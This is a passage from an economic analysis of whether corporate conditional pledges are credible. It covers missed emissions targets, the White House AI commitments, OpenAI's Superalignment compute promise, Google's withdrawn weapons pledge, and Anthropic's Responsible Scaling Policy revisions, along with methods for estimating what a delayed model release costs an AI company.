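Many corporate promises take effect only on a set date or if a stated condition is met. The second kind, a *conditional pledge*, costs the company nothing until the condition is met, which may never happen. In the 1970s, for example, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if they proved harmful. Most of AI companies' written safety promises also fall due later, so their value depends on what the companies do then.

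### What a conditional promise is worth

Let *p* be the chance that the condition comes about while the promise still stands. Let *K* be the cost of keeping the promise at that point and *B* the cost of breaking it, through lost customers, departing staff, lawsuits or stricter rules. A company that cares only about profit will pay whichever is smaller, so on the day it makes the promise,

expected cost = *p* × (the smaller of *K* and *B*).

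The expected cost is at most *p* × *B*, however large the promised sacrifice. The table shows invented cases, in millions of dollars.

| Promise | *p* | *K* | *B* | When it falls due, the company | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large sacrifice, weak penalty | 30% | 100 | 10 | breaks it | 3 |
| Large sacrifice, strong penalty | 30% | 100 | 150 | keeps it | 30 |
| Large sacrifice, unlikely condition | 2% | 100 | 150 | keeps it | 2 |
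| Small sacrifice, weak penalty | 30% | 5 | 10 | keeps it | 1.5 |

In the earlier two-firm example, being believed was worth 5 to a firm. A careless firm would make the promise in the first row, because it would gain 5 now and expect to lose 3 later. If that loss were five years away, a discount rate of 8% would reduce its present value to about 2. Even without discounting, the penalty for breaking the promise would have to be above about 17, which is 5 divided by 30%, to deter the careless firm. This is Fearon's tying hands, except that the penalty depends on a condition that may never be met. The less likely the condition, the larger the penalty has to be.

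A company can also reduce *p* or *B* after making the promise. If it is the one that judges whether the condition has been met, it can decide that it hasn't. It can rewrite the promise before it falls due, which usually causes less anger than openly breaking it, or it can stop mentioning the promise and hope nobody checks.

### Emissions targets that came due in 2020

For a promise with a date, *p* is close to 100%, because the date always arrives. Old dated promises are therefore a good place to look for *B*. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, a 2025 study by Lu, Kim and Jiang in *Nature Climate Change*, describes what happened to 1,041 companies that had set targets for cutting greenhouse gases by 2020. The companies had reported their targets to CDP, a non-profit platform for environmental disclosure.

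| What the company reported about its 2020 target | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met it | 633 | 61% |
| Missed it | 88 | 8% |
| Nothing that the researchers could find | 320 | 31% |

Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that in 2017 the airline Finnair set a target of cutting its carbon intensity, meaning emissions relative to the amount of business it did, by some 17% from 2013 levels by 2020. When 2020 came, Finnair's financial statements did not mention that target and gave new ones for 2025 and 2045.

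The companies that kept quiet had mostly done worse than the ones that reported. Among the 320 quiet companies, 117 had aimed to cut total emissions, and the researchers estimated that 63% of those would have missed. If the same share held for all 320, about 290 of the 1,041 companies missed their targets, more than three times the number that reported a miss. The true figure could be lower or higher, since goals tied to the volume of business, like Finnair's, may have had a different failure rate. Targets for total emissions should also have been easy to hit in 2020, because the pandemic had closed much of the world's industry and transport.

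Lu and colleagues could measure almost no consequences for companies that missed their targets. They found the 2020 sustainability reports of 78 of the 88 companies that had reported a miss to CDP. Only 26 of the reports acknowledged falling short, and only 16 did so in plain words. The researchers found no press releases about the misses. In news databases, they found coverage of only three of the 88 companies, all of which had already admitted the failure in their own reports. The press did not cover the vanished targets. Share prices and trading volumes did not react significantly to the outcomes, and the companies that missed did not see significantly more shareholder proposals, worse press or lower environmental ratings.

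Companies that set new targets, by contrast, received wide coverage and won approval from the agencies that rate companies' environmental records. So a company could benefit as soon as it set a target and face almost no consequences for missing it.

The absence of a market reaction is weaker evidence than it looks. With the 1.5% daily noise used earlier, the average loss among 88 companies over three days would have to exceed about 0.5% to be statistically significant, so the study could easily miss a small penalty. Investors also can't react to news that hardly anyone published. Lu and colleagues think that low public awareness may explain the lack of consequences. If so, breaking a promise that journalists follow closely could bring a larger penalty.

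Companies still make these promises. In *Emission Impossible*, Jones (2026) reports that 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025 and warns that many of the targets are at risk.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, to share information about risks, and to protect their *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy.

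These promises were conditional as well. The July version applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so a company that stayed behind the leaders had promised very little. The September version applied to models more powerful than the company's own best one. Nobody was assigned to check whether the companies complied, and there was no penalty for breaking the commitments.

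Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies, using only each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the answers. The whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 52%, according to the published version by Wang and colleagues. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Protecting model weights had the lowest average, 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on it. (A longer version also gives 22.9%, but the company scores it lists work out at 17%.)

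A company that scored zero may have done nothing, or it may have acted without saying so. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company with good security has some reason not to describe it. Wang and colleagues accept this, but they note that at least one company had disclosed something under each of the security questions, which suggests that the others could say more without putting themselves at risk. The 17% is therefore a fair measure of how well outsiders could check the promise, but not of how well the companies guarded their models.

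Some of the high scores mean just as little. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce either. All 16 got the point for reporting what their models can do, which any company does to sell them. The scorers also credited steps in the right direction even when the company was doing something else that undermined them.

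The scores also don't show that the promises changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%. Both groups had had more than 15 months to comply, so the researchers suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing business better. Much of what those companies promised may have cost them nothing because they were already doing it, like the factories that had cut their toxic releases before the 33/50 programme began.

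### OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI's first-place score included a point for advancing AI safety research. The scorers ignored leaks and press reports, so the score did not reflect what journalists had found about a more specific promise on the same subject.

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company said in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. *Compute*, the computing power used to train and run AI models, is one of AI companies' largest expenses and scarcest resources. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, wrote that 20% was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

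Ten months later, both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. According to Tech Brew, a later investigation by *The New Yorker* put the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

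Kahn's sources were anonymous and mostly sympathetic to the team, and the magazine may have spoken to some of the same people. But the sources agreed on the main point, and one disagreed with the rest only about when the trouble started. Leike also said publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

Proving a breach is harder, because OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. According to one source, the promise could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each of the four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the compute arriving in the fourth. If the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 is counted as 100 units, the first reading gives the team 80 units and each of the other two gives it 20.

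The 20% was also a share of a fixed base, which did not increase as the company grew. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI used 100 units of computing power in the first year and doubled its use every year after that, for a total of 1,500 units over four years. On the first reading the team would have received about 5% of the total, and on the others about 1.3%. OpenAI had not clearly promised a fifth of its machines, though someone who heard "20%" in 2023 might have pictured that.

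Even the reported 1% to 2% would not strictly break the promise on its loosest reading, which gives OpenAI four years, until July 2027. OpenAI had also promised the compute to the problem, not only to the team, and its announcement said it expected many teams to contribute. If it counts safety work across the whole company, OpenAI might be able to argue that it has since spent 20 units, but outsiders have no way to check.

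The promise eventually hurt OpenAI. The announcement was also meant to recruit people, and some of those it was meant to attract later became public critics. Kahn counted at least six other safety researchers who had left in recent months. But they left after the board tried and failed to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and some would probably have left anyway.

### Google and weapons

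In 2018 Google faced an outcry over Project Maven, its contract with the US Department of Defense. It did not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out certain uses of its AI, according to *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy campaign group. The excluded uses included weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, and surveillance that broke international norms (quoted in Data Center Dynamics).

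The pledge had no conditions or end date, so it bound Google from the first day. It probably cost little at first, because Google had already decided to let the one contract at issue lapse. The larger cost was the sales to armies and security agencies that Google might forgo in later years, which nobody in 2018 could have estimated reliably. The pledge still allowed Google to sell armies software for logistics or office work, because the principal purpose of such software is not to cause injury.

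Google removed the pledge on 4 February 2025. It promised instead "appropriate human oversight" and efforts to respect international law and human rights (Jersey Evening Post, 2025). Two executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained the new principles by citing a global competition for leadership in AI (Fortune, 2025). They also argued that democracies should lead AI development. Fortune noted that the change came a few weeks after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended Donald Trump's inauguration.

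A company that cares only about profit behaves this way when *K* grows over time and *B* doesn't. Google's stated reason fits this pattern, since giving up a customer costs more during a race for leadership. A sincere change of mind about whether democracies need AI weapons could also explain why Google dropped its promise, and the public evidence doesn't separate the two explanations. A change of management, a common reason for dropping promises, doesn't explain this case, because Pichai had announced the original principles himself.

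Google left the pledge in place for more than six years, longer than a company would need to if it wanted only a few weeks of good publicity. To work out what the pledge cost Google, an analyst would need to know which contracts it declined because of the pledge and which of those it would have lost to rivals anyway.

### Anthropic's pause clause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was the most detailed conditional promise in the AI industry. It was the first *frontier safety policy*, a published set of rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the website of the research organisation GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted something similar. California, New York and the European Union drew on these policies for their laws.

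Anthropic's policy listed levels of dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and matched each with a level of protection, called an "AI Safety Level" (ASL). The company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models were about to reach a capability level before the matching protections were ready.

A footnote weakened the promise by allowing an exception. At first the exception applied only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was close to causing a catastrophe. The second version broadened it to cover any developer that had passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that this would add little to the danger. If it did, it would admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government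 to regulate.

The clause therefore bound Anthropic firmly only if a model approached a threshold, the safeguards were late, and no rival that was less careful had already reached that threshold. If the chances of these were 80%, 30% and 40% (invented figures), *p* would be just under 10%. Even if a full pause would have cost Anthropic an enormous amount, the expected cost of promising one could have been modest.

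Anthropic did act on the policy by building and introducing the ASL-3 protections, which include filters that block dangerous requests, limits on access and tighter security. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewriting of the policy, has described how much effort they took. Anthropic would have done some of that work without a policy, since a company wants to protect its models from thieves anyway, but a careless company could have done it more slowly and spent less.

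### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0, which no longer contained the promise to pause. Williams and Freund describe these main changes:

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Anthropic pauses training or delays release | No promise to pause |
| Safeguards for more capable models | High by default, lower if rivals fall short | Lower by default, higher if rivals match them or Anthropic has a clear lead |
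| Security able to stop theft by hostile states | Anthropic's own commitment | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |
| Reporting on overall risk | No regular report | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering some internal models too |
| Plans for safety work | Broad standards for later levels | A published roadmap of goals that are "no hard commitments" |

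Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they proved more effective and cost about the same. Outside reviewers would examine a Risk Report only if the model was extremely capable and Anthropic had cut a significant amount from the published text. If Anthropic justified going ahead partly by comparing its risk with its rivals', the report would need approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

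The company mainly argued that if it slowed down while others did not, less responsible developers would take the lead and it would lose the ability to do safety research. Its second argument applies to any conditional pledge. Reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one.

In the formula, *p* and *K* are linked whenever a company judges for itself whether a promise's condition has been met. The more the company would lose by keeping the promise, the harder its managers will look for reasons why it doesn't apply yet, so a very demanding promise can end up binding less often than a mild one. Anthropic's argument is a convincing criticism of the old policy, but it supports having an outsider do the measuring at least as well as it supports dropping the pause. Version 3.0 leaves Anthropic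 to judge its own thresholds. Anthropic responds that no well-established organisation yet exists to do a broader review.

Williams and Freund, writing for themselves and not for GovAI, disliked the update at first but came to view it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so losing the promise seemed a smaller loss to them than to others. They think Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, kept the promise and used its escape clause when the time came, or dropped the promise openly and published more. They preferred the third choice. They think the second would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot.

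They also listed drawbacks. Without the promise, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because a report of high risk will alarm people less than a broken promise or a pause would. Other companies that had copied the policy might weaken theirs and skip the extra reporting. The new reports also rely largely on Anthropic's own account of itself.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

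Critics have mostly objected to the way people relied on the old policy, and less often to the decision to change it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes their case at length in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (1 April 2026). He accepts that Anthropic had reserved the right to revise the policy, but says that its employees presented it as binding, that people decided whether to support the company partly on that basis, and that Anthropic benefited.

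When a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior employee, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the pause clause. Oliver Habryka, a critic who runs the discussion site LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. That is his memory of private conversations, but it agrees with what Hubinger wrote in public. Hubinger says in his defence that he was stating what the conditions were and never claimed they would not change.

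The escape clause in version 2 is Anthropic's best defence, but it covers only part of the change. The clause let the company lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold first without equivalent protection. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic is willing to cross first under version 3.0. He also thinks Anthropic is arguably in the lead, which would make it hard to point to a rival that had crossed before it. If he is right, Anthropic dropped the condition that a rival cross first when that condition had become more likely to constrain it. However, nobody has shown that a pause was close, and even the critics give Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had broken any rule.

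The reaction is also evidence about *B*. Mainstream newspapers covered the change widely, and most described it as Anthropic walking back its safety promises, whereas only three of the 88 missed emissions targets made the news, so lack of attention was not the problem. But Mowshowitz writes that essentially nobody wanted Anthropic to pause just because it had said it would, if the pause made no sense otherwise. Habryka thought the old policy "obviously unworkable" and abandoning it the right decision, though he wanted Anthropic held accountable. People who think a promise should not be carried out are unlikely to punish a company severely for dropping it, which limited the penalty from the start.

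The damage to trust may be the greater harm. Mowshowitz connects the change with an earlier episode. Many people had understood that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, but it later did so and then said it had never promised not to. He now treats its new commitments as statements of intent. Sam Bowman of Anthropic replies that the company misjudged how favourable the political climate would be, and that the new commitments still have some force because outsiders can verify more of what it does. Mowshowitz has said he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for a long period at real cost to itself.

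### Making a breach expensive

Researchers have proposed several ways to strengthen these promises. Lu and colleagues suggest that companies announce in advance the date on which they will report whether they met a target, as they do with their earnings. Wang and colleagues want precise wording and a public report six months after a company signs. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic commit to a minimum number of staff or amount of spending for the goals in its roadmap, and require its board to approve the release of models above a certain capability.

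Most of these proposals make broken promises easier to see. That would help with emissions targets, hundreds of which disappeared without any press coverage. It would have made less difference to Google and Anthropic, which both changed their promises publicly. Cases like theirs call for a higher penalty. Stefan Reichelstein, an emeritus professor of accounting at Stanford, told Columbia News Service that a significant price on carbon immediately makes emissions targets more credible, because a company that misses its target has to pay for the extra emissions. The company has to pay whether or not reporters or customers notice.

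AI companies could create a similar charge for themselves by putting money in escrow, as Patell and Guest discuss for states. OpenAI, for instance, could have promised its safety team a fixed number of chip-hours each quarter, had an auditor count them, and agreed to pay an outside research fund for any shortfall. Payment for the first shortfall would have been due within months, while the team still existed.

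## Estimating the cost of restraint at an AI company

Setting such a payment high enough requires knowing what it costs an AI company to keep the promise. The methods that work for cigarettes and refrigerants need adapting, because AI companies usually delay a product instead of abandoning it, and a delayed product may be out of date within months. Most of the real figures come from Anthropic, which had to publish its finances before it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

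### The price of a delay

A company that releases a model late loses the revenue the model would have added during the wait, and perhaps some customers as well:

cost of delay = (*w* ÷ 52) × *R* × *m* + *V*

The cost of delaying a model can be estimated as (*w*/52) × *R* × *m* + *V*, where *w* is the number of weeks lost, *R* the annual revenue the model would add, *m* the margin, and *V* the future profit from customers who leave for good. If a model worth $10 billion a year comes out two weeks late, the company loses about $380 million of revenue. At a 50% margin, that is about $190 million of profit, before counting any customers lost for good.

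The weeks lost start on the date the company would otherwise have released the model, which may be later than the date it announced. Models can be late for technical reasons, and a company can call that a safety delay at no cost to itself.

Margins can change quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) draws on the prospectus Anthropic filed with regulators to sell shares. After paying for the computing power that served its customers, Anthropic kept 12% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 85% in the first half of 2026. An outsider using the year-old margin would have underestimated the cost of a delay by a factor of seven.

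Even the newer margin may understate the cost of a delay. Long contracts fix much of Anthropic's computing bill, and delaying a model would not reduce that part. If the chips stood idle, the company would save only fees to sales partners and some marketing, which together took about 19 cents of each dollar of revenue. The two-week delay would then cost at least 81% of the lost revenue, or $0.31 billion.

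*V* is the hardest term to estimate. Most of Anthropic's customers pay according to use, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), so they can quickly move work to a rival and back. But the five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. At the $81 billion run rate that *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), a German stock-market article, gives for the end of October, that is an average of about $4 billion a year each. If one such customer left for a year, Anthropic would lose about $2.7 billion of profit at a 66% margin, some 14 times the $0.19 billion in the example. The estimate can therefore depend mainly on whether one large customer leaves.

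### Chips that can do something else

Anthropic told investors that it runs its computing power as "a single, shared resource" and that customers want more than it can supply. If a company in that position holds back a model, it can use the chips to serve customers who are waiting for an older one. Suppose the new model would earn $3 of profit per chip-hour and the old one earns $2. The delay then costs $1 per chip-hour, and the loss falls from $0.19 billion to about $0.06 billion. The loss falls by less if the waiting customers want only the new model.

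Pausing training can raise revenue for a while. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing power to serve customers and at least $5.9 billion on computing power for training, research and internal use. Each dollar spent on serving customers brought in about $6.80 of revenue. A company that stopped a training run and sold the freed capacity could report excellent sales during the pause, although the extra customers would probably pay less than average. The loss would come later, when its next model was released late.

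When chips are scarce, an AI company that pauses training can sell the computing capacity it frees, which lowers the expected cost of the pause. The pause still has an expected cost, though. The company could have sold that capacity before and chose to train with it, so it presumably expected training to be worth more.

A pause costs Anthropic what its chips would have earned, but critics and companies can mistake the chip bill for the cost. By November 2026, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Of that, $69.8 billion was due within a year, or $1.3 billion a week, which Anthropic owes whether or not it pauses anything. Only a long pause could reduce the bill, since Anthropic can leave one of its largest contracts on 90 days' notice, but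 not before early 2027.

### A short lead

The formula gives every week of a model's life the same value, but a model probably earns most while no rival has a better one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that the top position lasted a median of about seven weeks.

If a company has a long lead, delaying a release by two weeks mostly postpones its sales, because customers have no better model to switch to. If the lead would last only seven weeks, the same delay loses 29% of the model's time as the best available, because the rival's next model still arrives on schedule. An eight-week delay could mean that the model never leads at all, which would lower *R* for as long as the model is sold.

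A delay also causes further losses if it pushes back later models. A company that releases four $10 billion models a year, each two weeks late, loses about $0.77 billion of profit every year until it catches up. But short leads may make customers less likely to leave for good, because buyers who expect the best model to change every couple of months have a reason to keep accounts with several companies.

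### Baselines and substitutes

Falling sales made the previous year a poor baseline for cigarettes, and rapid growth creates the same problem for AI companies. Anthropic took in $4.7 billion from January to March 2026 and $11.6 billion from April to June, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026), and its revenue reached $16.96 billion in the third quarter. If it had held back a model at the start of July, an analyst estimating the cost could have used any of these figures as the baseline.

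| Assumed path without the delay | Predicted third-quarter revenue ($ billion) | Apparent loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Same revenue as in the second quarter | 11.6 | −5.4 |
| Same growth in dollars | 18.5 | 1.5 |
| Same growth in percent | 28.6 | 11.7 |

None of these figures would measure the effect of the delay, because growth slowed for other reasons. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* mentions a strong model from OpenAI, customers' dislike of some of Anthropic's own models, and a possible summer lull.

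A difference-in-differences study that compares the company with a rival can overstate the loss from a delay. If customers move $100 million of spending from the delaying company to the rival, the gap between the two widens by $200 million, twice the company's actual loss. It would be better to compare customers of the same company who needed the new model's abilities with those who did not.

DuPont spent years and $500 million on substitutes for CFCs. An AI company that delays a model is usually still selling the previous one, so an analyst should check which of the company's existing models served the same customers. If 60% of the $10 billion would have come from customers already paying for the older model, *R* is only $4 billion, and the two-week delay costs $0.08 billion of profit. Releasing a restricted version, or selling the full model to selected customers, recovers part of that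 lost profit.

Using older models instead can be expensive, though. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, partly through greater efficiency. A company that holds back a more efficient model needs more chips to do the same work, which is a problem if chips are scarce.

### Share prices, now that one company has listed

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). OpenAI is still private. It has filed confidentially for a listing, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the listing would not happen in 2026. An event study is therefore possible only for Anthropic, though it would show very little so far.

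On 30 November Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and its shares rose about 7% at the opening (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026). They closed about 16% up, which added nearly $200 billion to the company's value. Investors are unlikely to have valued a six-week delay at anything like that much. MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding the company to a global index that evening, so index funds had to buy. Unconfirmed rumours that Anthropic had found new ways to break encryption had spread over the weekend. The shares had already gained about 11% the previous Friday (EconoTimes, *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches*, 2026). Investors may also have thought that caution would help the company with regulators, but outsiders can't separate that effect from the others.

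There is also no normal trading pattern to compare the rise with, because Anthropic had traded for only six days. Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn used about a year of trading for each company. *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026) reports a first price of $111.50, a low of $73.85 six days later and a close of $121.04 on 3 December.

Even if the share price becomes steadier over time, the delay's cost will still be too small to detect in it. If the unexplained movement settles at 3% a day, a one-day loss must exceed 5.9% to be statistically significant. At the $1.3 trillion valuation in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that is about $76 billion, nearly a year's revenue at October's run rate. The delay's $0.19 billion cost would move the price by 0.015%.

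Investors may also have already allowed for some restraint. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested this could lead some investors to discount the stock. Any such discount would be in the share price before a pause. Mowshowitz, however, thinks the prospectus played down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, which would make a later pause more surprising.

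For OpenAI, and for Anthropic before its listing, analysts have to use rougher prices. A funding round shows what some investors would pay, but rounds are months apart. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) reports that Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May 2026, when a round valued it at $965 billion. A change that large would hide the effect of one pledge. A round can show that a reputation for caution hasn't scared investors away, but not what any act of caution cost.

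Employees and early investors can sell existing shares between rounds in secondary sales, but the sellers are few, the prices are often private, and the company may limit who can buy. Informal markets do respond to big news. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's value on prediction markets fell by about 4% when its third-quarter revenue came out. But informal markets are too imprecise to measure small effects. On the day of the listing, informal trading implied an opening price of $100 to $107, which was 4% to 10% too low.

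The share prices of listed backers are even weaker evidence of what restraint costs. Amazon and Google each held a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. If a pledge cut Anthropic's value by 1%, each would lose a little over $1 billion, probably less than 0.1% of its own value. Both also rent computing power to Anthropic and sell competing models, so a pause at Anthropic could help or hurt them. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI raises the same difficulty. The effect of Google's own AI decisions is hard to see in its share price because it earns most of its revenue from advertising.

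Three papers from 2026 bear on the question, but none isolates the effect of safety pledges. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* found that companies whose shares tend to rise with AI stocks outperformed others by more around major model releases. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* studied other companies' shares around Anthropic's announcements early in the year. In its small, exploratory sample, the sharpest falls were among businesses whose revenue the new tools most directly threatened. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* found that the effect of exposure to AI risk news on returns differed by type of risk. But its peaks in news coverage mixed companies' voluntary commitments with new laws and executive orders, so it cannot show the effect of a pledge alone.

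### What restraint earns back

A reputation for safety helps with hiring, and the gain can be large. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026. If its reputation let it pay each of them $50,000 a year less (an invented figure), it would save $265 million a year, more than the two-week delay costs. But that saving would come from the company's whole reputation, and one delay adds only a little to that reputation.

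People who join an AI company for its safety reputation may also be the quickest to leave. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic for that reason, according to the commentary site The State of AI, and resigned within the year over safety concerns. An analyst should therefore count departures as well as recruits.

Restraint may also win business customers. The investment site inter.capital claims that Anthropic's legal structure and published safety research have made it the default choice in finance, law, defence and healthcare, but it presents this as a selling point and doesn't measure it. The same article puts Anthropic's share of companies' coding work at 42% to 54%, against roughly 21% for OpenAI, which suggests that many customers simply prefer the product. If safety wins contracts, Anthropic's lead over rivals should be larger among buyers who ask about safety than among those who don't.

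Competitors get part of any gain from a company's restraint. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a serious incident involving any company's AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. One careful company cannot prevent that, but if its care keeps the public calm, its rivals benefit too.

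Influence on regulation may be worth more than either staff or customers. Anthropic announced its November delay alongside proposals for new laws, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model could help build the next one. It said it would try a 14-day wait itself. If this voluntary wait makes a law for everyone more likely, its value to Anthropic depends on whom the law would slow most. A mandatory wait would slow companies that already use their models heavily for research, including Anthropic, while compulsory audits would burden small developers more. An outsider would have to estimate both effects before calling the proposals self-interested or costly.

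### The records that would settle it

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written of "costly delays". The company almost certainly has the records needed to estimate their cost.

| What outsiders have to guess | Record that would show it |
|---|---|
| Weeks lost | Release schedules and engineers' reports on whether the model was ready |
| Revenue the model would add | Sales forecasts made before the decision, with and without the delay |
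| Use of the freed chips | Weekly division of computing power between training, research and customers |
| Unmet demand | Requests the company turned away or slowed down for lack of capacity |
| Customers lost for good | Each customer's spending by model, before and after the delay |
| Gains in hiring | Offers accepted and refused, the pay in competing offers, and exit interviews |
| Gains in sales | Contracts won and lost, with the buyers' questions about safety |
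| Gains in regulation | Internal advice on how proposed rules would affect the company and its rivals |

Forecasts made before the decision matter most because they come closest to the cost managers expected. Anthropic says it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Minutes of those discussions would show whether anyone brought up the financial cost, and whether the company would have delayed a release anyway.

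Outsiders will probably see such papers only through lawsuits, regulators or auditors, but a stock market listing makes some of them public. In its prospectus, Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). On nine months' revenue of $33.24 billion, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, the most Anthropic could have lost in sales by cutting off all those customers. The actual loss would have been smaller, because Anthropic was short of chips and could have sold much of the same capacity to someone else.

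## Sales refused, releases held back and training paused by AI companies

Outsiders can't see those internal records, but they can ask what an AI company gave up, who estimated the cost, whether a substitute was on sale, what the company got in return and whether it later reversed its decision. Since 2022, AI companies have refused customers, held back models and stopped training runs. Nobody has published a cost estimate for most of these decisions.

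### Chinese-controlled customers

Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited the use of its models in China and some other countries, but companies there kept using them through subsidiaries abroad. In September 2025, Anthropic extended the ban to any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms in those countries, wherever it operates (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that an Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* the company wanted to limit Beijing's use of its technology for military and intelligence purposes. The executive put the effect on revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars".

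This estimate is unusually useful because the company gave it as the policy began, so it is close to the cost the company expected, which is the cost that bears on motive. But it covers lost revenue, and the lost profit depends heavily on the margin. Suppose the figure was $200 million a year, about 2% of Anthropic's run rate at the end of 2025. Anthropic kept 12% of its revenue after computing costs in the first half of 2025, and at that margin the lost profit would be $24 million a year. At the 85% it kept a year later, the lost profit would be $170 million.

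The lost revenue could also have grown. Anthropic's revenue run rate rose about ninefold between the end of 2025 and October 2026. If sales to its Chinese-owned customers had grown at the same rate, refusing them would by then have cost about $1.8 billion in revenue a year. However, Anthropic was short of chips in 2026 and could sell much of the capacity those customers would have used to others, so the lost profit may have been small.

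Within hours of the news that Anthropic would ban Chinese-controlled firms from using Claude, the Chinese AI company Zhipu released a kit for moving to its own, much cheaper model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI*. The kit made the ban less disruptive for the customers and harder for Anthropic to undo, since some of them would probably not return. An Anthropic executive accepted that competitors would pick up some of the business, The Decoder reported.

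Anthropic was arguably only enforcing a rule it already had. The bar may also have helped it against competitors, because ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, which the *Financial Times* named as likely to be affected, all develop their own AI models. Neither point fully explains the decision. Anthropic had tolerated the subsidiaries until then and could have continued to, and a company indifferent to how the Chinese military used AI would have had little reason to stop. If Anthropic hoped for goodwill in Washington, any it gained didn't last, because six months later the Pentagon declared the company a security risk.

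### The Pentagon's terms

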